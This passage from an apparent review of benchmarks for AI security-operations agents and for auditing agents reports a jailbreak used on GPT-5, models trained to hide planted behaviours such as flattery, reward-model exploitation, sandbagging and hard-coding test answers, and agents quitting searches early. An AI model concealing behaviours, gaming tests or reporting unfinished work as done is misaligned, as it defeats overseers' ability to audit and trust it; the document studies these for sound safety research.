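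GPT-5 caught 52 of the 55 attacks and raised no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 but mistook 7 of the 80 harmless alerts for attacks. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini caught 47 and mistook 34 harmless alerts for attacks. The choice of model makes a large difference, and the best models did far better than any of the five original methods on ALERT-BENCH.

Much of that gap may come from the test. SIABENCH gives the agent the right evidence at the start, so it cannot fail by searching in the wrong place. One of the two collections also keeps attack traffic and harmless traffic in separate recordings, so an agent might recognise an attack from the general character of the recording without examining the connection behind the alert. The models may also have read about these collections in training. The example alert that Jajodia and colleagues print still has its date, time and network addresses,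 and the publishers of the collection it came from have released the times of their attacks.

The sample is also small. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%, enough to overwhelm a SOC where attacks are rare. GPT-5 also refused some of the benchmark's tasks as violations of its usage policy, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions, to make it finish them.

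### Teams of agents on real company alerts

Both of those tests use attacks that researchers staged. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) instead uses investigations that analysts carried out in companies' own SOCs, with names and addresses disguised. Four of its seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security company.

CORTEX is a team of agents in which one manages the process and another decides which type of investigation the alert needs, such as one for a suspicious login or a newly created account. Specialist agents then gather the evidence, and a final agent writes the report. If any specialist recommends escalation, the alert goes to a person.

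CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It took a median of 152 seconds per alert instead of 45 and used nearly six times as much text. As with AIDA, it is hard to tell whether the higher score came from using a team or from the team's instructions. The specialists apply criteria written for each kind of alert, such as whether two logins are more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for anyone to have made the journey. Wei and colleagues gave the single agent examples of each kind of investigation but don't say whether they gave it those criteria.

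The CORTEX paper's main result is a fall in the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. The paper says this rate is calculated over alerts that the system judged not to need action, which is not the usual definition. Taken literally, it would mean that 14.2% of the alerts CORTEX dismissed should have been escalated. The paper lists recall among its measures but doesn't report it, and it doesn't name the model or give the number of alerts in the test set. The study suggests that a team of agents can outperform a single agent on realistic alerts, but a SOC could not use it to estimate how many attacks the system would miss.

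### Tests too small to support their conclusions

Some published results rest on very little evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment comparing fixed rules with an agent built on a small Mistral model. The rules had a recall of 0.75 and the agent 1.00, and neither raised any false alarms. Lazer and colleagues concluded that triage by language models "can reduce missed detections and improve efficiency without sacrificing precision".

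The test consisted of six invented alerts. A recall of 0.75 is possible only if four of them were attacks, so the whole improvement was one more attack caught, and perfect precision meant only that the agent flagged neither of the two harmless alerts. An agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch four out of four about once in every 16 attempts. The time saving was also simulated. Lazer and colleagues present the agent as a minimal prototype to illustrate feasibility, which it does, but they draw a conclusion from it about triage in general.

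Repeating a test on one attack reveals very little about how a model would handle a different one. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, ran each of four models 100 times on half an hour of logs from an attack and 100 times on half an hour without one. The agent investigated the same imagined alert each time, which read only "Suspicious behaviour". The models recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average, which measures how consistently they handle that particular attack.

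GPT-5-mini labeled the attack malicious all 100 times, but it also labeled the harmless logs "uncertain" all 100 times. A SOC using it on cases like these could not close any alerts. Searching also helped. When the researchers gave the models only the alert and a short summary of the logs, none of them identified the attack in any run.

### A test with late-2026 models

The most recent evidence comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 4 in November. Canale built a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access to fix a fault. Conventional software combines weak warning signs into alerts and passes them to the model, with up to 25 of the underlying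 events and some background on the people and machines involved.

In a simulated two-day period, Gemini 4 closed 44 of 49 false alarms. It also closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it could see part of an attack. Some of those attacks had set off other alerts that stayed open, so Canale also counted whole attacks. The model closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected. Letting it investigate with tools reduced that number to 9, but it then left 14 false alarms open instead of 5.

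| Test | Model and method | Attack alerts dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1, Direct-Prompt | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1, AIDA | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| SIABENCH | GPT-5 | 3 of 55 (5%) | 0 of 80 |
| SIABENCH | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 55 (2%) | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| Canale | Gemini 4, no tools | 21 of 59 (36%) | 5 of 49 (10%) |
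| Canale | Gemini 4, with tools | 18 of 46 (39%) | 14 of 49 (29%) |

Gemini 4, the newest model in the table, has one of the worst miss rates. Canale ran it at low reasoning effort, in a simulation that deliberately included harmless look-alikes, so this result is no reason to think it is worse at triage than GPT-5. It does mean that newer models still miss attacks and that miss rates from different tests can't be compared directly.

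Canale addressed this by limiting when the model can close an alert. In the final design, any alert above a set risk score goes straight to an analyst, and the model can close other alerts only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 attacks, of which 102 would have reached an analyst regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It still closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. On three further simulated periods, generated after the design was fixed, it lost 4 of 23. The limits helped a great deal, but part of the protection came from attacks setting off several alerts.

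### What labelled replays can and cannot show

Replays are most useful for comparing designs. Because every method investigates the same alerts, a large difference between two methods is unlikely to result from one receiving easier cases. Researchers can also examine every missed attack, which no working SOC can do. They found this way that agents treat an empty search as reassurance, and a SOC could check its own agent's records for the same pattern.

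The error rates are much harder to apply to another organisation. ALERT-BENCH's main sample, for example, contained no innocent web errors. The rates also depend on information that recordings usually lack. Tsegai and colleagues point out that some alerts remain ambiguous until someone checks whether the activity was approved maintenance or part of an employee's job. An agent might do better than the tests suggest if it has access to records of approved maintenance and job duties, or worse if the company keeps poor records.

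A replay also contains only the attacks its makers thought to stage. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts from some types of attack and then tested it on others. The model wrongly closed 11% of attack alerts of the types it had seen and 36% of those it hadn't. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts made it worse in all six attempts, and it then closed between 43% and 86% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types. Canale's scoring favored closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. Canale suspects that the model learned to exploit this, though the experiment could not confirm it. A SOC that trained an agent on its own past alerts could run into the same problem without noticing, because its old alerts contain few examples of new attacks.

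Finally, a correct verdict doesn't show that an agent has understood the attack. SIABENCH also contains 25 longer exercises, in which the agent has to work out what an intruder did from memory dumps, malicious files or network traffic. GPT-5, which had judged 132 of the 135 triage alerts correctly, answered about 81% of the questions correctly in an average exercise, but it got every question right in only five exercises, compared with eight for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models often failed because one early mistake, such as not extracting a malicious file from the traffic, made later questions impossible to answer.

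## Tests of open-ended investigation and threat hunting

Deciding that an alert is real only starts the investigation. When the agent escalated the alert about the accountant's laptop, it had not established who else received the attachment, whether the intruder had reached other machines, what data had left the company, or whether a stolen password still worked. An investigator needs these answers before shutting the intruder out, because one overlooked account can let the intruder back in. A threat hunter has to find the same answers without an alert to start from.

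Open-ended investigation is harder to do and to grade than triage. Each finding determines the next search, so an early mistake can hide everything that follows. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of five linked steps right has a 59% chance of completing the chain. An investigator also doesn't know how many traces there are to find, and has to judge when to stop. *DiagChain* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks, reviews recent tests and links success to the length of the investigation, the amount of data to search, the format in which the model receives that data, and the budget.

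Two tests from 2026 gave results that seem to conflict. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, published in April, the best model found 3.8% of the malicious events. In LEGION, agents found more than 80% of the traces they were looking for.

### Hunting without an alert

The *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses recordings of 106 attack procedures from a public collection of Windows logs. A simulator combines them into campaigns, shifting the times and disguising the names so that a model cannot just remember the originals. Each campaign gives the agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The agent searches it with SQL, the standard database query language, and must submit the exact time of each malicious event.

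According to *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, by the security conference Black Hat MEA, the agent also receives a general threat briefing and may run up to 50 queries. It isn't told which machine or user to look at.

Chona and colleagues ran five models on 26 campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 3.8%, and no run by any model found every malicious event. The researchers set a pass mark of 50% recall on every tactic in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four did not reach it on any.

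Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, has since tested 11 models in more than 880 runs, and none passed. Black Hat MEA reports that Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events at an average cost of $17.98 per run, GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. Some models treated the task as finished and stopped before using all their queries. In triage, agents made a similar mistake when they dismissed an alert because a search returned nothing.

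The meaning of the low scores depends on the answer key, which Chona and colleagues derived from Sigma rules (detection rules in a widely used open format). A SIEM running the same rules would presumably find most of the malicious events without AI. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can find on its own what good rules would catch automatically. It is a much weaker test of whether an agent would find attacks that the rules miss, which is the usual reason for hunting.

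Simbian also has a commercial interest in the result. *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* (MSSP Alert) identifies Kumar, one of the three authors, as the company's co-founder and chief executive. Simbian sells AI agents to SOCs, and argues that a model fails on its own because it lacks software that supplies context and keeps an investigation going. In its press release, Simbian claims 95% accuracy in customers' systems using some of these techniques. That figure can't be compared with 3.8% recall, because accuracy can be high even if an agent misses every attack.

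### Starting from an alert

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a lead to follow. Its five authors all work for Legion Security, which sells AI software to SOCs. They built a simulator in which a company's employees log in, send email, open files and run programs according to their jobs. The simulator adds innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as late-night work, logins while travelling, bulk file copying and bursts of failed password attempts.

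A security expert wrote 74 attack templates, ranging from single actions that take minutes to campaigns that last several days. Each time a template runs, the simulator picks a new victim and new attacker addresses, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The agent receives a short alert, such as one from an email filter that has flagged a suspicious message to a named employee at a given time. It can then search the company's records with tools modelled on commercial products, and must write a report of what happened.

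The report includes a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an internet address, domain or email account that the attacker used. Amouyal and colleagues compared each list with the true one. They ran GPT-5.5 in five ways, including a single agent that searches freely, an agent that plans first, and a team of specialists. Recall was between 0.82 and 0.88, and precision between 0.61 and 0.72. For an attack with ten indicators, a typical report would list about nine of them, plus four items unrelated to the attack. A SOC that blocked everything on that list would disrupt legitimate work, and the missing indicator could leave the attacker a way back in.

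The agents were better at gathering evidence than at interpreting it. Their searches returned 89% to 97% of the attack events, and their reports contained 91% to 96% of the conclusions the researchers expected, as graded by a judge model. Amouyal and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 98.

### Slow fraud and dishonest employees

Long campaigns were harder, though less so than Amouyal and colleagues expected. The agents' searches returned 97% of the events in attacks that lasted hours. For attacks that lasted days, the share fell to 82% at one simulated company and 86% at the other.

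The agents scored much lower on some attacks. In one, a fraudster takes over an email account, waits for a genuine invoice and redirects the payment over several weeks of plausible messages. The agents' searches returned between 37% and 76% of the events in this attack. In another, an employee approves a malicious app that then copies email and files a little at a time, and the agents found 44% of the events. They usually noticed the first suspicious event but did not trace what followed in other systems.

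Theft by insiders was also difficult to find. The searches found 50% to 66% of the events when an employee downloaded large amounts of data before resigning, and 56% to 83% when an employee stole source code. Every login in these cases is valid and the employee is allowed to open the files, so there is no malicious address to find. The agent has to compare the employee's activity with a normal month to notice that they are downloading far more than usual, or from projects they don't work on.

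### Agents compared with playbooks

Amouyal and colleagues also built four fixed playbooks, for stolen accounts, phishing, malicious software and data leaks. Each runs 13 to 19 steps and then asks a language model to write up the evidence. The researchers report that the agents did significantly better than the playbooks on recall and on the F1 score for indicators, but give no figures.

The playbooks had obvious gaps. None of them searches the cloud logs, although nine of the 74 templates are attacks on cloud services. The playbooks for stolen accounts and phishing search logins only within two days of the alert, so they would miss much of a fraud that lasts weeks. A SOC that had written playbooks for these attacks would have covered both. The comparison supports the claim that an agent can handle cases its designers left out, but it doesn't measure the agent's advantage over well-maintained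 playbooks.

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) describes a workflow that falls between a playbook and a free investigation. The model works through 30 analytical tasks in order, using nine kinds of operation. Models did better with this guidance than when they reasoned freely. AIDA's strict rules about evidence may have helped in triage for a similar reason.

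### Results by model

The other models Amouyal and colleagues tested found a similar share of the indicators but differed widely in how many benign items they wrongly included.

| Model | Recall, free search | Precision, free search | Recall, ReAct | Precision, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
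| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The GPT-5.5 figures are averages over five victims per attack and the others use only one, so small differences mean little. But more than half of the indicators that GPT-5.6 Luna reported with ReAct were wrong, compared with about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Terra.

When these four newer additions each worked as a team of specialists, their recall rose to between 0.94 and 1.00. The rise may be due to the tools rather than to teamwork. LEGION has a threat-intelligence service where an agent can look up whether an address is known to be malicious. The service takes its data from the answer key, and one of its functions lists every known indicator. One specialist in the team has only the threat-intelligence tools, so it may have requested that list. Gemini 3.1 Pro's team found 94% of the indicators but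 only 37% of the expected conclusions, which is what copying a list would produce. This explanation is a conjecture, because GPT-5.5's team did not show the same jump in recall.

The service probably raises the single agents' scores too. Real reputation services often have old reports or none, as in the accountant's case. When Amouyal and colleagues gave agents only a database query tool and a reduced service that answered "malicious" or "benign", ReAct's recall fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.83. They did not remove the service or make its answers wrong.

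### Why the two results are so far apart

| | Cyber Defense Benchmark | LEGION |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A general threat briefing | An alert with a time and a first lead |
| Records to search | 75,000 to 135,000 | 600,000 or more than 2 million |
| What the agent must find | The exact time of every malicious event | Each address, domain, link or email account the attacker used |
| Budget | 50 database queries | 20 model calls, each of which can start several searches |
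| Best or main model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| Source of the answers | Detection rules | The attack templates |
| Recall | 3.8% | 82% to 88% |

Better models explain little of the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored no higher than 3.8% on the first test but found 75% to 82% of the indicators as a single agent on the second. The amount of data also explains little, since LEGION has far more. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events, ReAct's recall fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 and its precision from 0.69 to 0.65. Tripling the amount of harmless but suspicious activity made even less difference.

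Scores depend heavily on the unit being counted. Suppose an attacker's address appears in 400 log records, and the agent identifies the address but flags only 15 of the records. LEGION would count one indicator out of one, a recall of 100%. The Cyber Defense Benchmark would count 15 events out of 400, or 3.75%. Simbian's own figures support this explanation. Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events but had a coverage score of 0.46 in the same test, which MSSP Alert describes as an average success rate of 46%, against a pass mark of 50%. The coverage score seems to measure how much of each tactic the agent detected, without requiring it to list every record. If so, Opus 4.6 detected almost half of the attackers' activity but flagged few of the records that showed it.

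The starting point probably accounts for much of the rest, because an alert that names an employee rules out most of the company. Neither team tested this by running the same attacks with and without an alert. The closest evidence comes from ExCyTIn-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark, where scores vary with the number of steps between the starting clue and the answer.

Nobody has measured how much the scores may have depended on the budgets and answer keys. LEGION's 20 calls could produce more than 50 searches, but some models in the Cyber Defense Benchmark stopped before using all their queries, so a larger budget would not have helped them. LEGION's agents could look up attackers' addresses in data drawn from the answer key, while the Cyber Defense Benchmark's key includes whatever the detection rules matched.

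The two results are compatible. An agent working in a SOC can usually reconstruct most of an attack from a good lead, along with some harmless activity it mistakes for part of the attack. If it is told to search the logs for anything suspicious, it will probably miss most of the malicious records and may still report that it has finished.

### Progress on a single test

The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how fast agents are improving. Following one test over time is a better way to measure that. *ExCyTIn-Bench* uses records of simulated attacks in a Microsoft Azure cloud system, spread over 57 log tables. The researchers drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses involved. A language model then wrote 7,542 questions. Each question gives the agent one point on the graph as background and asks for another. The agent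 has to query the tables to get from one to the other, and earns partial credit for clues it finds on the way.

The best score in the first results, in July 2025, was 0.368. By October, GPT-5 with high reasoning had reached 0.562, according to Microsoft. In November, Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.5 to the results on its *ExCyTIn-Bench* project page, with a score of 0.606. That was still the best score when the researchers presented the work at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. These scores include partial credit, so 0.606 does not mean the model answered 61% of the questions correctly.

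That is a large improvement for about four months. All the models in the LEGION table are newer than Opus 4.5, so 0.606 probably understates what current agents can do. But the questions are public, and later models may have been trained on them. Microsoft also uses feedback from the benchmark to improve its own security models and products, so a high score for one of those would be weaker evidence of ability than the same score for a model whose developers had never used the test.

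*CTI-REALM*, a related Microsoft project by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, tests whether an agent can turn a report about an attacker's methods into a lasting detection rule. The agent reads the report, works out how the relevant logs are organised, tries some queries and writes the rule. The researchers mark the result against emulated attacks on Linux machines, cloud services and Azure's system for running containerised software. They also give credit for intermediate steps, so a developer can see whether an agent misunderstood the report or wrote a faulty query.

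Writing detection rules could be a more practical use of agents than hunting through raw logs. A rule can run on every new record with very little computation, and an engineer can check it before it goes live. But a bad rule will keep producing false alerts or missing attacks until somebody notices.

### Reading logs without searching them

An agent can fail because it searched in the wrong place or because it misread what it found. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests only for misreading. Researchers from the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley, and Google gave five models the relevant logs in chunks of 400 or 1,000 lines, with no search tools. The logs record low-level activity on a computer, such as a program opening a file or making a connection.

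The test has 51 scenarios, 25 from the researchers' own machines and 26 from a large public dataset. The models had to decide whether an alert was real, find how an attacker had arranged to keep access to a machine, find connections to other machines that could give the attacker control, or detect stolen data being sent out.

Most of the models raised too many false alarms. On the alerts from the public dataset, all five flagged every attack. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless chunks, and GPT-5, one of the two best, flagged 12, or about 8%. One harmless recording covers a single minute on one computer and fills 28 chunks. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have about a 90% chance of raising at least one false alarm in that minute.

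Results also varied by task. GPT-5 found all seven data thefts in the two sets of scenarios and made three false reports. But in the public dataset, it found only 1 of the 19 connections to other machines that an attacker could have used. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on that task, but it found only seven of the 19 and made 30 false reports. Four-fifths of its reports were wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, because there were 61,121 log lines.

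When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were usually accurate. Unusual file or program names, or a lot of activity in a short time, often caused false alarms. Smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones, and rewording the instructions helped some models but made others worse. Anand and colleagues therefore warn against using the test to rank models. The models date from 2025, and several scores are based on five attacks or fewer, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact rates.

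### What more money buys

Longer investigations cost more, so a SOC needs to know whether they find more. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026; no affiliations given) compares cost and success on a public training exercise from Splunk, a company that makes SIEM software. The exercise has 31 scored questions about two attacks on a fictional company, in which intruders deface its website and encrypt its files for ransom. For 23 questions, the agent receives the answers to earlier ones, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole attack alone. After a wrong answer, it can take a hint and try again for fewer points.

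The researchers also gave some models the questions without access to the records. The exercise dates from 2017, so discussions of the answers may well be in the models' training data.

| Model | Score with tools | Score from the question alone | Cost | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% | $28.80 | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% | $33.66 | 1,567 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% | $44.29 | 1,357 |
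| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% | $32.04 | 309 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% | $56.42 | 1,481 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | Not tested | $43.50 | 4,450 |

The costs cover three attempts at the full set of questions, so Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per question. They leave out the SIEM and the time an analyst would need to check the answers.

Opus 4.8 could earn half of its points without looking at any evidence, so its 93.9% is hard to interpret. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are more convincing, because both scored under 20% from the question alone and about 90% with the records. Some of that difference could come from models declining to guess when they have no tools, but most of it probably comes from real investigation.

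Kassianik and colleagues conclude that careful searching matters more than a large budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash made seven times as many tool calls as Opus 4.8 and scored 21 points lower. Doubling its spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5.5 either, although on ExCyTIn-Bench a lower reasoning setting had cut GPT-5's score by nearly 19%.

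They also argue that attacking benefits more from extra spending than defending does, but their figures support this for only some models. They compared each model's final score with the score it would have had if stopped at 80 cents per task. The extra spending raised Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges and by 2.6 on the investigation questions. GPT-5.5 instead gained more on the investigation questions (6.9 points) than on the hacking challenges (2.6).

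The researchers ran the three GPT-5.6 models again in late July, after OpenAI had verified their account. All three scored 12 to 14 points lower on the investigation questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 91.4% to 78.8%. The cause could be the account's new status, a change in OpenAI's systems or something else that differed between the dates. The drop is larger than the gap between many of the models in the table, so a SOC that chose an agent based on one test would need to retest it from time to time, even if the model's name had not changed.

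### What simulated companies leave out

Every alert in LEGION leads to a real attack, and the Splunk exercise and every database in the Cyber Defense Benchmark also contain one. An agent in these tests is always wrong to conclude that nothing happened, although that is the usual conclusion in a working SOC. The study by Anand and colleagues did include harmless recordings, and its false alarms suggest that agents might find attacks where there are none. If so, LEGION's precision of 0.61 to 0.72 would probably be lower in a working SOC, because it was measured only on investigations of real attacks.

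The harmless activity is also simpler than in a real company. LEGION's simulator produces four kinds of suspicious-looking behaviour, with at most three instances per employee in a given period. Real employees share passwords, leave forgotten scripts running and keep their old access when they change jobs. Amouyal and colleagues accept that copying a company exactly is nearly impossible without its actual logs, and using those would raise privacy problems. They are still working on a larger comparison with human analysts, so it is not yet known whether an analyst with the same alert and tools would produce a cleaner list of indicators than GPT-5.5.

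Simulated records are also unusually complete. In a real investigation, some machines may never have sent their logs, the oldest records may have expired before anyone noticed the intruder, and the intruder may have tampered with the rest. A simulated attack leaves the traces that its author wrote into the template, and the agent's tools can search all the logs that contain them.

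## Tests of auditing agents on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test an auditing agent much as they test a threat-detection agent, by creating the problem themselves. They train a fault into a model and see whether the agent can find it. Because they know which behaviour they planted, they can score the audit against it.

### The auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). In these tests, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to uncover it. The purpose is to learn how much an audit misses, which auditors cannot tell from finding nothing in an ordinary model.

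In the original game, the target model secretly aimed to get high scores from a reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during training, by exploiting that program's biases. This hidden aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, a team had to name the aim, and three of four human teams did.

Human teams are hard to test repeatedly. Anthropic points out that nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that there are too few experts for reliable statistics. An agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it many times with and without a given tool to see what the tool contributes.

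### Anthropic's three agents

In July 2025, Anthropic reported tests of three auditing agents with different jobs.

| Agent | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden aim in the original auditing game | Succeeded in 13% of single runs, and 42% of the time when another agent pooled many runs |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named | In 88% of runs, the test told models with the behaviour from models without it |
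| Red-teaming agent | Look for any worrying behaviour, with no hint of what it might be | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

Anthropic's investigator agent succeeded in 10% to 13% of single runs, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. Single investigators tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which produced the 42% success rate it publicised. If four independent runs each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. Pooling many runs did no better, so either the investigators kept making the same mistakes or the agent that combined their findings often failed to recognise the right answer.

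Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, and acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative despite its precautions. The investigator relied heavily on searching the target's training data, where it could trace an odd behaviour to the documents that had caused it. If a fault arose naturally, those documents might be very rare, or no particular documents might have caused it.

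Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the same game without the training data. The auditing agent had a new tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading and writing, into ordinary text. A second copy of the model tries to rebuild the activations from the text, and training favours descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. The agent won 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other tools for reading activations. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other means.

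The evaluation builder had an easier task because a researcher told it what to look for. According to VentureBeat, it ran five times on each of ten models whose system prompts instructed them to misbehave, so its 88% success rate would be 44 of 50 runs. Anthropic says the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the agent will probably do better than 88% on an obvious behaviour and possibly much worse on a subtle one.

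The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and passes the suspicious ones to a person. This leaves much of the work to that person, who has to read many transcripts to decide which contain a real fault. The agent succeeded in 7 out of 10 cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of 56 target models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or "solving" impossible programming problems by writing in the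 answers that the tests expect.

Each behaviour comes in four versions because the researchers planted it in two ways and then trained the model to conceal it in two ways. To plant the behaviour, they trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

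Many models would then describe their behaviour when questioned. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put this confession rate at about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. To lower these rates, they ran an automated attacker that drew out confessions, rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stronger method, KTO, also penalised the original confessions and cut the rates to about 2% and 1%.

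The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and most versions have one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent lists up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if a judge model decides that any guess describes it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running each 16 times on every target, for a total of 11,648 audits.

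### Which tools helped

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits (about 37% in the March summary). The best tools raised the rate above 50%.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
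| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all take the target out of its usual role. With text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of replying in a conversation. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. None of these tools helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself, but they became useful when a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

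Tools that read or alter the target's activations were less successful overall, although some helped a lot with particular targets. One target pushed back against AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. In one version of this target, chat alone exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, while a tool that describes activations in words exposed it in 14. Prefilling with a helper model exposed it in 15, without access to the target's internals.

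The scoring is generous, because a developer who received ten guesses would still have to find out which were true. An agent that always included flattery in its ten guesses would succeed on the flattery models without investigating anything. Every target in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a later tool that reached 59%. They planted hundreds of known behaviours in copies of one model, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached it to other copies with behaviours not used in the training, those copies often described their behaviour correctly. They reported 53% for the next-best tool, but the current AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper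 model, so the add-on may have almost no lead.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a reconstruction of the model from the original auditing game. It exposed 16 of 52 odd habits, compared with two without it, but never the aim of pleasing the reward model. In another test, two target models hid abilities by deliberately doing badly. With the add-on, they reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of answers, but models with quite different planted behaviours also reported it in 15.8%. An auditor would therefore need many answers and a comparison model before drawing a conclusion.

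### The model that flatters Anthropic staff

One target model in AuditBench gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditing agent has no reason to mention an employer, so it can submit poor research plans on many subjects and get a fair review each time. The agent rarely found the behaviour through chat alone, and none of the tools for reading activations helped.

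User sampling revealed the secret. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The tool gives the target the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, so the target writes the sort of message it expects a user to send. This target wrote messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The version trained on conversations learned only from its own replies, but the user messages it wrote still revealed who the users in those conversations were.

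The agent then tested its hypothesis by sending the target similar requests from users at different AI companies and comparing the replies. The target praised Anthropic's researchers effusively and gave the others ordinary feedback. With user sampling and a helper model, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the weaker training against confession.

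### Why good evidence often did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent by asking a judge model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools that passed did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the audits where it had text completion without a helper model, it never called the tool at all. A helper model's prompts reliably elicited some behaviours planted through documents, but the agent working alone found them only about 15% of the time. The agent also used prefilling badly, often choosing opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

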